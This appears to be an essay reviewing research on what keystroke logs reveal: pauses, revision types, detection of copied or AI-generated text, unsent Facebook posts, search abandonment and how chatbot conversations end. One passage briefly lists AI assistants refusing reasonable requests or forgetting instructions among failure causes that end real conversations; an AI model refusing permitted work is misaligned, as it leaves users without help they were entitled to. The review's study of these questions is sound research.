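The person who asked about dizziness pressed a key every 0.2 seconds, so their threshold is two seconds. IRIS would label the first burst as translating and the six-second wait as planning. It would label the removal of "to feel dizzy" as local revision because the deleted words contain no punctuation. To work while the person is still typing, IRIS also gives the rest of a burst after a revision the same label, so "to be tired all the time" would count as revision too. The 12 seconds before Enter would be labeled planning again, although there was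 nothing left to write. These rules don't distinguish replacing one symptom with another from improving the wording.

The label "planning" also implies more than the rule behind it supports. Zhang and colleagues define a long pause as planning and idea generation, or hesitation and struggle. They acknowledge that gaps between the theory and their categories are unavoidable. They grouped writers by how the writers divided their time among the categories, then compared the groups by essay score, essay length and time spent. That comparison can show that the categories relate to performance, but it can't show what a writer was thinking during a pause.

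Zhou and colleagues tested IRIS with 14 writers in single sessions and 11 writers over 74 sessions, and interviewed them about what they had seen. They did not check the labels against a record of what writers were thinking at the time. Many writers found the history useful, and some said it matched their sense of how they worked. One complained of a "measurement gap" between their thinking and what the software could infer. Another wondered how much of the planning was necessary and how much was procrastination, which the label can't show.

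Those interviews can't replace an accuracy test, because writers adjusted their memories based on what the software showed them. One participant was glad it had recorded pauses they hadn't noticed, but someone who didn't notice a pause can hardly confirm its cause afterwards.

### Asking writers when they get stuck

A better check is to ask people during the task. Yoshida, Tateno and colleagues (2026) did this in *AToM CoWriter* while preparing a writing assistant that offers help unprompted. Sixteen engineers each spent 40 minutes writing a short story in Japanese. After ten seconds without typing, the editor played a sound and asked whether they were stuck. If they were, they chose one of six processes from the Flower and Hayes model of writing and explained the difficulty aloud. They could also report being stuck at any other time.

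Across the 152 reports, the median pause before reporting was 12 seconds when the writer was evaluating the text, 16 when putting ideas into words, 19 when revising, 27 when generating ideas, 30 when organizing them and 76 when setting goals. These differences suggest that pause length gives some information about the kind of difficulty. But the sound played after ten seconds influenced when people reported. The study also collected labels only for moments when writers felt stuck, so it can't show how to tell a stuck writer from one who is thinking productively.

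Yoshida and colleagues then tested whether software could recover the writer's answer. One program used only behaviour, such as recent typing speed, deletions, scrolling, text length and time since the start. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, received either the text alone or the text with a summary of the behaviour. Neither system received the length of the pause.

The averages published for each process imply that 81 of the 152 reports were "generating ideas", which matches the researchers' description of about half. A program that always answered "generating ideas" would be right 53% of the time. If the six processes are grouped into planning, translating and reviewing, a program that always answered "planning" would be right 74% of the time.

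The table also includes macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into one score for each process and then averages those scores equally, so a program can't score well if it misses the rare processes.

| Program | Accuracy, six processes | Macro-F1, six processes | Accuracy, three groups | Macro-F1, three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest answer | 53% | 0.12 | 74% | 0.28 |
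| Behaviour only | 45% | 0.18 | 72% | 0.46 |
| Text only | 47% | 0.21 | 74% | 0.39 |
| Text and behaviour | 54% | 0.30 | 79% | 0.63 |

The best program was barely more accurate on six processes than a constant answer. Its macro-F1 was clearly higher because it recognized some of the rarer processes, which a constant answer always misses. Adding behaviour to the text improved the scores on every measure. Even these scores probably overstate the language model's ability, because its prompt described how people behave in each process, and the researchers drew those descriptions from the same 152 reports they used in the test.

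### Boredom, engagement and struggling students

Most attempts to detect a typist's state during a task have come from education. In *Towards Automated Detection and Regulation of Affective States During Academic Writing*, Bixler and D'Mello (2013) had 44 people write three essays each on a computer that logged their keystrokes. Immediately afterwards, the participants watched a video of their own face alongside a recording of the screen and named their emotional state at 15-second intervals. Bixler and D'Mello calculated 12 features from the log for each interval, including the amount typed and the shortest time between keys. They kept only the intervals labelled bored, engaged or neutral, which made up 72.9% of the total.

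The best detector distinguished boredom from engagement with 87.0% accuracy and a kappa of 0.374. Kappa measures how far a detector gets from chance agreement (0) towards perfect agreement (1). Together, the two figures imply that chance accuracy was about 79%, so the detector improved on chance by about 8 percentage points. Bixler and D'Mello describe the result as 38% above random guessing, which appears to refer to kappa, not to a difference in accuracy.

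The chance level is so high because one state was much more common than the other. If the detector assigned the two labels in roughly their true proportions, about 88% of the intervals had the more common label, and always choosing that label would have been as accurate as the detector. The kappa still shows that the detector identified some of the rarer cases. With neutral included as a third label, accuracy was 56.3% and kappa was 0.171, which implies a chance level of about 47%.

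Besides typing data, the best models used participants' scores on the ACT, a college admissions test, and their ratings of how interesting they found the task. The detectors worked to some degree on people whose data was not used to train them. But an assistant wouldn't normally know a new user's test scores, and a user who has just rated a topic as dull has already revealed part of what the detector is supposed to infer.

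Programming exercises have a firmer label, since the code either works or doesn't. Kofune, Shimari and Matsumoto (2026), in *Predicting Struggling Students in CS1 Programming Using Keystroke-Level Editing Features*, used logs from CodeBench, a platform that records each edit, run and submission, to try to predict early in an exercise which students in an introductory course would fail to solve it. At the earliest stage, editing features alone gave an AUC of 0.654 and did better than records of the programs students had run.

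An AUC of 0.654 means that, given one student who will fail and one who will succeed, the predictor ranks the failing student as more at risk about 65 times in 100. That could help a teacher decide whom to visit first in a crowded class, where a wrong choice wastes a minute, but the predictor is too weak to justify telling an individual student that they are lost.

A student can fail an exercise without being confused, for example by running out of time, or solve it after ten minutes of confusion. Boredom, the state Bixler and D'Mello detected best, is even further from confusion. Park and colleagues' experiment on expertise comes closest to an assistant's situation because its participants typed questions to a chatbot. But it labeled users by their familiarity with the topic, and people can ask clear questions about subjects they hardly know.

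### The six-second pause

The person who typed "is it normal to feel dizzy" waited six seconds before changing "dizzy" to "tired". That pause almost certainly belongs to the long component, but several explanations fit it.

| Possible cause | What the log might contain | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Rereading the question | Only the pause | Eye tracking |
| Deciding which symptom matters more | A deletion, then the other symptom | The user's own account |
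| Reluctance to mention dizziness | The same deletion | The user's own account |
| Not knowing how to put the question | A deletion, perhaps several attempts | The drafts, and the user's account |
| Reading a suggested completion | A request for a suggestion | A record of what was on the screen |
| Checking something in another tab | The page loses focus and regains it | The focus events are usually enough |
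| Someone at the door | Usually only the pause | The user's own account |

The deletion right after the pause makes reconsideration more likely than an interruption, but someone who returns from answering the door may also reread the question and change it. Earlier messages from the same person would help a little. If they stop for six seconds at the end of most questions, this pause is probably a habit, and if they almost never do, something unusual happened.

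Researchers could test how much can be inferred from a typing log by deliberately causing pauses. They might interrupt some participants, give others a question that is hard to phrase, and ask a third group to write about something embarrassing. They could then train a program on most of the participants and test whether it correctly identifies the cause of each pause in the rest. If it did no better than always choosing the most common cause, the log would not contain the information needed to tell these pauses apart.

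An assistant could also ask the user, but the question would interrupt the thinking it was asking about. An engineer in Yoshida and colleagues' study said that when the sound went off while they were organizing their ideas, they sometimes lost track of their thoughts.

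## What deletions and rewriting show about how a text was made

A deletion is usually easier to interpret than a pause, because a full log contains both the words the writer removed and the words that replaced them. By comparing them, a researcher can often tell whether the writer was fixing a typing error or changing what to say. Many studies instead count all deletions together, without separating these two kinds.

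### Four common kinds of revision

*A Process-oriented Dataset of Revisions during Writing* (Conijn, Dux Speltz and colleagues, 2020) classifies 7,120 revisions by 65 students writing essays or summaries in English. Trained annotators watched replays of the typing that also marked where the student was looking. The table gives the average share of a student's revisions that fell into each of four kinds. The chat-box examples are invented.

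| Kind | Share | Example | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing repair | 50.8% | "tierd" becomes "tired" | A few deletions in or just after a word, then nearly the same letters |
| Rewording | 21.0% | "all the time" becomes "constantly" | Whole words deleted, then other words with the same meaning |
| Change of meaning | 13.9% | "dizzy" becomes "tired" | The same kind of trace as rewording, or an insertion with no deletion |
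| Distant edit | 13.8% | The user goes back to add "for a teenager" | A click or arrow keys, then typing or deleting in the new place |

The shares overlap because a distant edit can also be a rewording, and annotators marked every plausible kind when they couldn't settle on one. Students also corrected grammar (9.0%), punctuation (6.4%) and spelling (2.6%). In 7.4% of revisions, the student deleted some characters and retyped them.

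Typing repairs and spelling corrections look alike in the finished text. Someone who types "tierd" may have mistyped a word they can spell, or may not know the spelling. Conijn, van Waes and van Zaanen argue in *Typoo or orthographic error?* that researchers should separate the two because they are different mental actions and mixing them distorts counts of revisions.

Rewording and changes of meaning are harder to tell apart, even for people. Annotators in the 2020 study almost always agreed on whether a revision had happened, scoring 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Their agreement was 0.75 for rewording and 0.59 for a change of meaning. It fell to 0.22 when they had to say what kind of change of meaning it was, such as adding support or toning down a claim.

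Keystroke records don't show what prompted a revision. *A Product- and Process-Oriented Tagset for Revisions in Writing* includes this trigger among the properties researchers can use to describe a revision, but Conijn and colleagues left it out of their dataset because neither keystrokes nor eye tracking revealed it. Writers can also review a text without changing it, which leaves no deletion to classify (*Writing as a Self-Organized Critical Process*, 2026).

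### What a Backspace count mixes together

A program has to identify which keystrokes belong to a revision before it can classify the revision. In *Automated extraction of revision events from keystroke data*, Conijn, Dux Speltz and Chukharev-Hudilainen (2021) define a revision event as starting when the writer deletes something, or moves the cursor elsewhere and inserts something. It ends when the writer goes back to producing new text or starts another revision.

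In one example, a writer types "I wriet", deletes the misspelled word, and types "write every day". The writer then replaces "every day" with "novels and poems.", starts a new sentence with "Some ti", and changes that to "Somedays".

| Deleted | Typed as part of the revision | Probable kind | Characters deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| "wriet" | "write" | Typing repair | 5 |
| "every day" | "novels and poems." | Change of meaning | 9 |
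| "e ti" | "edays" | Rewording | 4 |

The total of 18 deleted characters doesn't describe any of the three. It is also harder to find where a revision ends than where it starts. After deleting "wriet", the writer typed three words, but only "write" repaired the error, and a program can't know that from key names alone. The researchers had people mark the endings, then trained a program on those marks. It predicted revision events with what they call relatively high accuracy. *From Granular Revision Operations to Meaningful Revision Units* (2026) likewise treats grouping edits into revisions as a judgment that depends on context.

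Some logging tools record the whole history in a compact form called S-notation, with deletions in square brackets, insertions in braces, and a numbered bar at the point where the writer stopped to revise. The question about dizziness would read "is it normal [to feel dizzy]1 |1 to be tired all the time". The notation keeps the deleted symptom and its position, but it doesn't mark which of the following words replace it.

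Counting Backspace presses also misses revisions that need none. A user who goes back and inserts "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence without deleting anything. Someone who selects a paragraph and types over it removes far more text than someone who fixes a typo, without pressing Backspace. It is just as easy to overestimate revision from the count. The students' revisions deleted 3.5 characters on average, so the 13 deletions in the dizziness example could be about four ordinary repairs.

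Counting typing repairs together with other revisions can hide differences between writers. In the 2020 dataset, undergraduates and graduate students who were native speakers didn't differ reliably in how many revisions they made at the cursor. After the researchers removed typing repairs, graduate students made 22.4 such revisions per 100 words and undergraduates 13.9. That difference only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers made several comparisons, so the result needs to be replicated. But it suggests that some of what looks like hesitation in less experienced writers may be typing repairs.

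### Copied text

Deletions and pauses have given the best results on the narrower question of whether the typist composed the text or copied it. For *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs* (2024), Crossley, Holmes and colleagues collected 4,992 argumentative essays from paid online workers, who each had 30 minutes to write. They chose 500 of the better essays, assuming these would resemble what an AI model produces. Other workers then retyped those essays word for word from the screen.

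From each log the researchers calculated 155 measures and kept 65. They trained four kinds of program on 70% of the essays and tested them on the other 300. The best program was right about 297 of them, or 99%, and the other three scored between 96% and 98%. These averages are for measures that helped the best program most:

| Measure | Composed | Copied |
|---|---|---|
| Average pause, counting pauses over 0.2 s | 1.6 s | 0.75 s |
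| Characters inserted into earlier text | 308 | 11 |
| Words deleted | 115 | 17 |
| Revisions | 126 | 52 |
| Final text as a share of everything typed | 82% | 95% |

People who copied a text still made 52 revisions each, probably to fix typing mistakes. They had little reason to reword sentences or add arguments, since someone else had already composed the text.

The researchers write in their discussion that the program flagged two honest essays and missed one copied essay, but the labels in their table of errors show the reverse. The discussion is probably correct, because only its counts give 150 essays of each kind in the test set. One of the two flagged writers had deleted nothing. The researchers suggest that both may have planned carefully before typing, or may have used an early AI model, in which case their essays were wrongly labelled honest.

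Two false alarms in 150 is a rate of 1.3%, which matters more when copying is rare. If 50 of 1,000 essays were copied, the program would flag nearly all 50 and about 13 honest ones, so about 80% of the flagged essays would be copied. With only 10 copied essays, that share would be about 43%.

The task also excluded most of what students do with AI, such as paraphrasing, copying only part of an essay, using AI suggestions, or trying to hide the copying. The two groups were different people, recruited at different times, so some of the difference may come from who they were. The essays averaged 365 words. Crossley and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with texts of about 650 characters, in which a program separated copied text from emails with 78% accuracy. Chat messages are usually shorter than that.

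Paraphrasing makes AI use harder to detect from typing data. Roh, Kumar and Ngo (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Cheating Detection in Korean Language via Keystrokes*, had 69 Korean students answer questions in three ways: on their own, by rewording an answer from ChatGPT, and by retyping one. In cross-user tests, detectors recognized 94% to 100% of retyped answers but only 71% to 87% of reworded ones, depending on the detector. They misjudged 5% to 17% of honest answers. Eighteen people who judged answers without typing data recognized 42% of the reworded ones, while random guessing among the three labels would give 33%.

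Accuracy also depended on the kind of question. Programs that used the timing of particular keys were up to 93% accurate when training and test covered the same mixture of questions. When Roh and colleagues trained them on easy questions and tested them on demanding ones, or the reverse, accuracy fell below 72%. Programs that used pauses, bursts and deletions did better in this test, at 81% to 87%. A chat assistant receives many kinds of requests, so pauses, bursts and deletions would probably be the safer features to use.

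People can also fake a keystroke log. In *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics*, Mehta, Kumar and colleagues (2025) built artificial logs by drawing key timings from a person's averages and adding Backspace presses at random. Their detectors outperformed programs that examined only the text, but did worse on the harder attacks. On unseen writers and texts, their F1 scores (precision and recall combined) ranged from 64% to 96%.

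### Text that arrives from an AI model

Many people don't retype what an AI model writes. They accept a suggestion or paste a passage, and then edit it. Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, tested whether logs reveal this, using four sets of data:

- 1,447 sessions in which people wrote stories and essays with suggestions from GPT-3, an early language model
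- records from 243 programmers who worked with AI help
- 5.1 million keystrokes by students in a 2019 programming course, before such tools were common
- simulated sessions of "delegation", in which someone pastes in nearly the whole text and then edits a little of it

Their program sorted writing and programming sessions into three groups: little or no AI use, collaboration with AI, and delegation. It recognized delegation almost perfectly, with F1 scores of 0.998 for writing and 0.997 for code. It mistook one of 1,447 real writing sessions and one of 219 real programming sessions for delegation.

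Delegation was easy to detect because the researchers had defined it as text arriving suddenly. In the simulated sessions, one to three pasted blocks made up at least 90% of the document. The largest burst was typically 1,477 characters long, compared with 167 to 242 in real sessions. A rule that flagged any burst over 511 characters caught 97% of the simulated sessions but also flagged 1.7% of the real ones. When the simulation pasted text in smaller pieces, detection fell to 82.5%. The researchers acknowledge that someone who retyped the AI's text at a natural pace would escape a detector that used only timing.

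Ordinary collaboration was much harder to detect. The detector's F1 score for it was 0.94 in writing, but 1,253 of the 1,447 real sessions were collaborative, so a program that recognized delegation perfectly and called everything else collaborative would score 0.93. In programming the detector scored 0.70, while the same rule would score 0.75. The detector was therefore hardly better than this rule at recognizing collaboration, though it did find some sessions with little or no AI use.

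Deletions in prose didn't help much in telling whose words were on the page, since writers deleted 7.2% of the characters the AI had supplied and 9.6% of their own. In code, by contrast, only 14% of accepted suggestions survived intact. Programmers who collaborated with AI had a deletion ratio of 0.49, compared with 0.19 for those who worked alone and 0.04 in simulated delegation. Heavy deletion in code can therefore accompany heavy AI use, and almost no deletion can mean that the programmer barely changed what the AI wrote.

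A writer who accepts one suggestion after another without much thought escapes detection, because the text arrives in small steps. Honest people can also trigger a flag by dictating, pasting a teacher's template, or drafting in another program. Davalos and Zhang conclude that a flag can start a conversation with a student but can't establish misconduct.

Seeing how a text was written affects how people judge it. In *Understanding How Students use ChatGPT in Writing and How Instructors Perceive it*, fifty instructors graded six essays, first as plain text and then after watching a replay of how the students had written them. The median grade fell from B to C+.

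### Feedback on how a student wrote

Three related studies gave Google's Gemini model a student's essay with a time-stamped history of the draft and asked it to comment on the writing. In each study, undergraduates whose first language wasn't English wrote an essay on a web page in 20 minutes. The page saved the text every three minutes and whenever the student pressed Backspace, grouping presses less than three seconds apart.

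Zafar, Minhas and colleagues (2025), in *I Wrote, I Paused, I Rewrote*, gave 20 students feedback from a model that could see their saved drafts. One comment described a student choosing between "competence" and "persistence" as the theme of an essay. Such a comment is fairly well supported, because the saved drafts can contain both words. But 10 of the 18 students who answered a survey were uneasy that the feedback still criticized mistakes they had already fixed, which the model couldn't have known about from the final text alone.

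In *Can You See Me Think?*, Zafar, Yousaf and Minhas (2025) generated feedback on 52 essays with and without the writing history. The model's scores hardly changed. The researchers report a significant gain for organization, averaging half a point on a five-point scale, but their table can't be right. It lists ten essays with a positive difference and fifteen with a negative one. Even if all ten had gained the maximum of four points and all fifteen had lost only one, the average gain across all 52 essays would be 0.48.

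The comments on revision are more informative than the scores. Coders found that 46 of the 52 comments referred to pauses and 46 referred to uncertainty. The software didn't record full key timings. It saved the text when the student pressed Backspace or at the next three-minute mark, so a long gap between saved versions could mean that the student had stopped or had typed steadily without pressing Backspace. The researchers compared a sample of comments with the logs and found a matching revision each time. The model therefore hadn't invented those edits, but the comparison doesn't test the reasons it gave for them.

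Zafar and Yousaf (2026), in a later paper also called *I Wrote, I Paused, I Rewrote*, asked 43 students about this difference. Forty-one agreed that the system had found the places where they revised or hesitated, and 32 agreed that its analysis matched their thinking. They state that the system's claims about what a learner intended or thought were the model's interpretations, not direct measurements.

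Some students rejected those interpretations. One said the system had mistaken backspacing for self-doubt when they had been typing fast and fixing spelling. The system told another student that fewer revisions near the end showed stronger focus, but the student had been running out of time. Five of the 43 students described surface corrections that the system treated as deeper changes.

The other students' agreement is weak evidence that the model understood them. Most people revise an introduction and struggle with some sentences, so a general comment about this will often feel accurate. The study had no group that received feedback without the history. A stricter test would give some students comments the model wrote from another student's log, to see whether they agreed just as often.

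### Whether heavy revision is a sign of lying

Lying can take more effort than telling the truth, because the writer has to invent details and keep them consistent. That effort would probably lead to longer pauses and more rewriting. To measure this, researchers need truthful and untruthful texts from the same people, since some people revise a lot even when they are telling the truth.

Mehta and colleagues describe a collection of typing logs from Stony Brook University, in which 196 online workers wrote restaurant reviews and short essays about gun control and gay marriage. Each person wrote some texts that gave their real opinion and others that contradicted it. In a second condition, participants retyped texts they had written earlier. Retyping shows how often a person makes typing errors when they aren't composing, and researchers can compare that with the person's revisions while composing.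 Mehta and colleagues used the collection to distinguish composing from retyping, not real opinions from false ones.

An assistant would have neither baseline for a new user. The task also differs from deceiving someone who might be harmed. The participants wrote against their own opinions at the researchers' request, much as a law student prepares the other side's case, so a detector trained on their texts might respond to unfamiliar arguments rather than dishonesty. Each text also ran to more than 100 words, while the question about tiredness has nine.

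Another difficulty is that the effect of dishonesty on revision depends on the kind of dishonesty. Someone who invents a story in a chat box may revise more than usual, while someone who pastes in a prepared one may not revise at all. In Crossley and colleagues' data, honest writers made more than twice as many revisions as people who copied, so a teacher who treated heavy revision as suspicious would question the students who had written their own essays.

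Even if people revise more when lying, most heavily revised messages would be honest if few messages are deceptive. Suppose people revise heavily in half of their deceptive messages and a quarter of their honest ones, and that 20 messages in 1,000 are deceptive. Flagging heavy revision would then catch 10 deceptive messages and 245 honest ones, so 96% of the flagged messages would be honest.

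## What unsent drafts show about intent

Deleted text sometimes shows what someone was about to say, but a count of deletions doesn't. Text goes unsent when a person replaces some wording before sending a message, deletes the whole message, or leaves a draft in the box and never returns to it. How much of the text survives in each case depends on what the app records.

| Event | Record of every state of the draft | Timing summary | Record of whether text existed |
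|---|---|---|---|
| The user changes "to feel dizzy" to "to be tired all the time" and presses Enter | Old and new wording, with times | 13 deletions and two long pauses | The user typed and sent something |
| The user types "is it normal to feel dizzy" and deletes all of it | The question and the time of its removal | 26 characters typed, 26 deleted | The user typed something and sent nothing |
| The user types the same question and closes the tab | The question and the time of the last key | 26 characters typed, no deletions | The user typed something and sent nothing |

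Discarded text is easiest to interpret when the user replaced it with other wording, because the sent message shows what they preferred. Deleting a whole question is also a decision, but the log contains no replacement. If the tab closes before the user sends the question, they may not have decided anything about it, since their laptop battery may have run out. A log that records only whether text existed can't distinguish a deleted question from one lost when the tab closed.

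### Posts that Facebook users didn't publish

Das and Kramer (2013), in *Self-Censorship on Facebook*, measured how often people began writing something on the site and didn't publish it. They drew a random sample of about 5 million English-speaking users in the United States and Britain, and analyzed 17 days of behaviour in July 2012 for the 3.9 million with enough data. Code in the page tracked any text of at least five characters typed into the post or comment box, and counted it as "censored" if the user hadn't shared it within ten minutes.

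By this measure, 71% of users held something back at least once. They held back 33% of the posts they started and 13% of the comments. The rate for posts was highest in groups (38%) and in status updates (34%), and lower on friends' timelines and event pages (25% each). The rate for comments varied less, from 11% on timeline posts to 15% on photos.

Das and Kramer attribute the pattern to audience. A status update could reach any of its author's friends, so the author may find it hard to judge who will object. A group has a known audience, but its members may doubt that a thought is relevant enough to post there. The researchers had expected people who use groups and friend lists to hold back less, but found that they held back more. They proposed the relevance explanation after seeing that result, so it needs its own test.

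Das and Kramer chose not to record users' words or keystrokes. The user's device did the counting and sent Facebook only a yes-or-no value for whether someone had entered text. This protected users, but nobody could check the unpublished text. Someone who typed "Happy" and then answered the phone for 15 minutes counted as censoring a post. Das and Kramer acknowledge that such false positives probably inflated their rates. They probably also missed cases, because someone who deleted a confession and posted a joke within ten minutes would look like someone who had simply posted.

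A writer in Slate (2013) objected that Facebook was treating thoughtful discretion as a fault and studying it to reduce it. Das and Kramer's paper partly supports this reading, since they argue that the site loses value when people don't post. But they also give examples of posts that people were wise to withhold, and they warn against trying to lower their measure of self-censorship, because it doesn't separate wise decisions from unfortunate ones.

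### Why people held back

Sleeper, Balebako, Das and colleagues (2013), in *The Post that Wasn't*, had 18 Facebook users send a text message whenever they thought of posting something and decided against it. After a week of this, the researchers interviewed them about 122 of these items and asked why they had not posted them.

The most common reason for not posting, for 34% of items, was that the post didn't fit how the person wanted to appear. Avoiding an argument, not wanting to offend, fear of being boring and inconvenience each accounted for roughly a fifth. One woman kept quiet about a fight with her boyfriend because the post sounded "grumpy", but said she would have told a small group of friends who knew her well. Participants would probably have shared 60 of the 122 items (49%) if they could have chosen exactly who saw them.

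These figures describe a small and unusual group. The researchers recruited only people who often held back posts, and one participant supplied 24 of the items. Many of the items were only thoughts, which would have left no trace in a text box.

Most of these reasons concern the reactions of friends and relatives, who aren't present when someone writes to an AI assistant. Facebook's 33% therefore can't be used to estimate how many prompts people abandon. But a user may still worry that someone else will read the prompt, such as the company's staff or a partner who shares the account, and could delete a question they still want answered.

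### Leaving because the search worked

Search companies have studied a similar problem for longer. A person who searches for tomorrow's weather may read the forecast on the results page and leave, but for years these companies treated a search without a click as a failure. *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (Li, Huffman and Tokuda, 2009) calls it good abandonment when the results page meets the user's need without a click or another search.

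The three Google researchers sampled searches that users had not followed with a click or another search within 24 hours. They had no way of knowing what any user had wanted, so they judged from the wording whether a results page could in theory have answered each search. In the United States, this was possible for 54.8% of abandoned searches on phones and 31.8% on PCs. The figures were 49.8% and 23.3% for China, and 32.3% and 19.0% for Japan. These are upper limits, because the researchers included doubtful cases and imagined an ideal results page. Google's actual results pages clearly or possibly answered 70% of the answerable searches on phones and 56% of those on PCs.

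*Leaving So Soon?* (2012) surveyed searchers afterwards and also asked them for their reasons as they left. It found that one in five abandonments had nothing to do with satisfaction. A detector that labels every departure a success or a failure would mislabel these cases.

Researchers separate good abandonment from bad by what people do on the page. For *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search* (2016), Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues gave 60 people five short tasks on a phone, such as finding a recent sports score, and asked how satisfied they were. Satisfied users tended to swipe less and to keep the answer in view longer, relative to its size. Total time on the page had no significant relationship with satisfaction, perhaps because people linger both when reading an answer and when they can't find one.

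Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, updated this work at Microsoft for results pages on which a language model writes an answer. Trained judges who watched recordings of whole search sessions rated 53.2% of the abandoned searches successful and 6.5% of the searches with a click unsuccessful. Difficult sessions were overrepresented in the sample, so these aren't rates for ordinary traffic.

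| Test | Source of the labels | Searches without a click | Always giving the commoner answer | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, phone tasks | Searchers' own ratings | 461 | 68% | 75% |
| Williams and colleagues, logged phone searches | Paid judges | 3,489 | 55% | 68% |
| Hwang and colleagues | Trained judges | 1,895 | 53% | 68% |

The 75% figure probably overstates the detector's performance. Participants rated whole tasks, so Williams and colleagues had to label the individual searches, and they marked any search followed by another in the same task as unsatisfied. One of the detector's features was whether the user had rephrased the search, which partly reveals the label. In the test on logged searches, the first two judges also had trouble, agreeing only 73% of the time.

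Hwang and colleagues' detector misclassified about 600 of the 1,895 abandoned searches. That error rate is too high to draw conclusions about one person, but such a detector can still help compare two designs across many users if it makes the same errors with both. In seven of 12 experiments, its result agreed with the change in how often people used the search engine. The result was inconclusive in four experiments and disagreed in one. Hwang and colleagues don't use the detector when a new design changes the signals it depends on, such as scrolling.

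AI answers have also changed the meaning of a click. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that search engines usually treat more than 30 seconds on a linked page as a good sign. When an AI overview, or summary, appears above the search results, the same visit may mean that the overview left something out or made the user curious about a related subject. The paper's system therefore uses a language model to interpret each action in light of the search and the overview before predicting a rating. The system predicted users' own ratings better than the other methods tested. Most of the ratings came from a questionnaire below the overview on a commercial search engine, and people who left at once would have been unlikely to complete it.

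*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an AI overview and 16% of visits to pages without one. The overviews may have answered more questions, disappointed more people, or appeared more often for searches that would have ended the session anyway. Because the study was observational, we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

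### Conversations that stop

A chat assistant answers in the place where the user asks, so the user can read the answer without clicking anything, as on some search results pages. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) analyzed three collections of chatbot conversations and found goodbyes in only 23.2%, 11.5% and 11.8% of conversations. Goodbyes were more common in long conversations and appeared in more than half of the longest ones. Short chats therefore normally end without a goodbye, whether or not the answer helped.

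For *MonitrLLM* (2026), Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues collected 194 ChatGPT conversations from 25 college students, along with each student's account of what they had wanted and how it went. Conversations with only one student message failed 12% of the time, compared with 30% for those with follow-up messages. About 75 of the conversations ended after one exchange, and about 66 of those had succeeded, so a program that treated leaving after the first answer as a sign of failure would usually have been wrong. The students chose which conversations to submit, so these rates may not hold for all their chats.

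Some of the students who kept going eventually gave up. One stopped after a long coding session because it was "too much work to continue troubleshooting". Another sent 16 follow-up messages and rated the conversation 4 out of 5, but noted in writing that about a tenth of the answers were inaccurate. Neither the transcript nor the way the conversation ended would have revealed this.

Implicit feedback is user behaviour treated as a judgment of an answer when the user gave no explicit one. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a system for finding faults in AI agents, lists abruptly ending a session among its high-confidence signs of dissatisfaction, alongside a thumbs-down. A thumbs-down is an explicit judgment, but the evidence on searches and chats doesn't support giving the same weight to a user leaving. The mistake would matter more if a company also used departures to train its model.

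*Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) covers 67 episodes in which people received shopping advice from an assistant. In 49 of them, the user sent no relevant later message. The study records the outcome of all 67 as unobserved, because someone who stopped writing may have bought the product, bought another one or lost interest.

Language models are also poor at predicting when a person will stop. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), researchers sorted the endings of real conversations, mostly with coding tools, into normal completion, unknown, and seven kinds of model failure, such as forgetting an instruction or refusing a reasonable request. They then gave models 735 other conversations, one turn at a time, and asked after each answer whether the user would continue. Gemini 3 Flash picked the exact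 turn where the user stopped in 10.7% of trials and GPT 5.4 in 3.9%. Choosing one of the eight turns at random would succeed in 12.5%. Gemini also predicted a departure slightly more often in conversations that ended normally (64.5%) than in those that ended after a failure (58.6%).

A user's next message can help show whether they were satisfied with the last response. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) found that software could detect self-reported dissatisfaction to some extent from what people wrote next, particularly when their style differed from their earlier messages. A person who leaves sends no next message but may have started one. Someone who types "no, I meant" before closing the tab was probably dissatisfied, while someone who types "thanks" probably wasn't. Unsent drafts could make departures easier to interpret, but using them would mean collecting text that people decided not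 to send or didn't get around to sending.

### What "to feel dizzy" could mean

Even a log that keeps both wordings of the example question is compatible with several accounts of what the user meant.

The user may have been looking for the right word. People use "dizzy" loosely, and this user may have noticed that they felt drained rather than unsteady. In that case, an answer that discusses dizziness would address a symptom they don't have. Alternatively, the user may have both symptoms and plan to ask about dizziness next.

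The question might also concern someone else. Neither "Is it normal to feel dizzy" nor the version about tiredness specifies who has the symptom. The user may have started to ask about their mother and then decided to ask about themselves first. In that case, an assistant that combined the two versions would attribute the mother's dizziness to the user and might suggest a cause that fits neither of them.

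What deleted words reveal about intent depends partly on whether they state a fact or make a request. Deleting a fact is only weak evidence that it is false. Suppose someone types "I'm allergic to penicillin, what can I take for a sore throat?" and removes the first half to keep the question short. They no longer want to mention the allergy, but they still have it, and an assistant that knew about it could give a safer answer.

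Deleting a draft is much stronger evidence that a user decided against a request than that they still want it. Someone might type a threat to a neighbour, delete it, and ask for help with a polite letter about noise. The threat shows that they were angry, and perhaps that they considered sending it, but they decided to write a polite letter instead. If the assistant treated the threat as the user's real aim, it would be acting on an intention the user had already rejected.

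However, people may often delete words they still mean. Sleeper and colleagues found that participants would have shared about half of what they withheld if the audience had been different, which supports this. A user who deletes an embarrassing symptom may still want help with it. But the same finding is also a reason not to read the draft. If the user deleted the words to keep them from the assistant or the company behind it, passing the draft to the assistant shares them with the audience the user rejected. Nothing in the log distinguishes this user from one who deleted the words to save space and wouldn't mind the assistant reading them.

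In the example, the assistant does not need the deleted words. Someone who complains of constant tiredness can reasonably expect to be asked about other symptoms, and a user who is dizzy can then choose to say so. Reading the draft would help more when no natural follow-up question would bring out the missing fact, as may happen with the allergy. Even then, the assistant could ask about allergies before suggesting a medicine.

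### Drafting for a reader

People who expect someone to read their drafts have a reason to draft differently. They could write in a notes app and paste the result, work out the wording in their heads, or avoid the subject. The people with the most to hide would probably change first, so the remaining drafts would contain mostly typing errors and harmless rewording. The operator would then learn little of what it had hoped to, and users could no longer freely try out a sentence before sending it.

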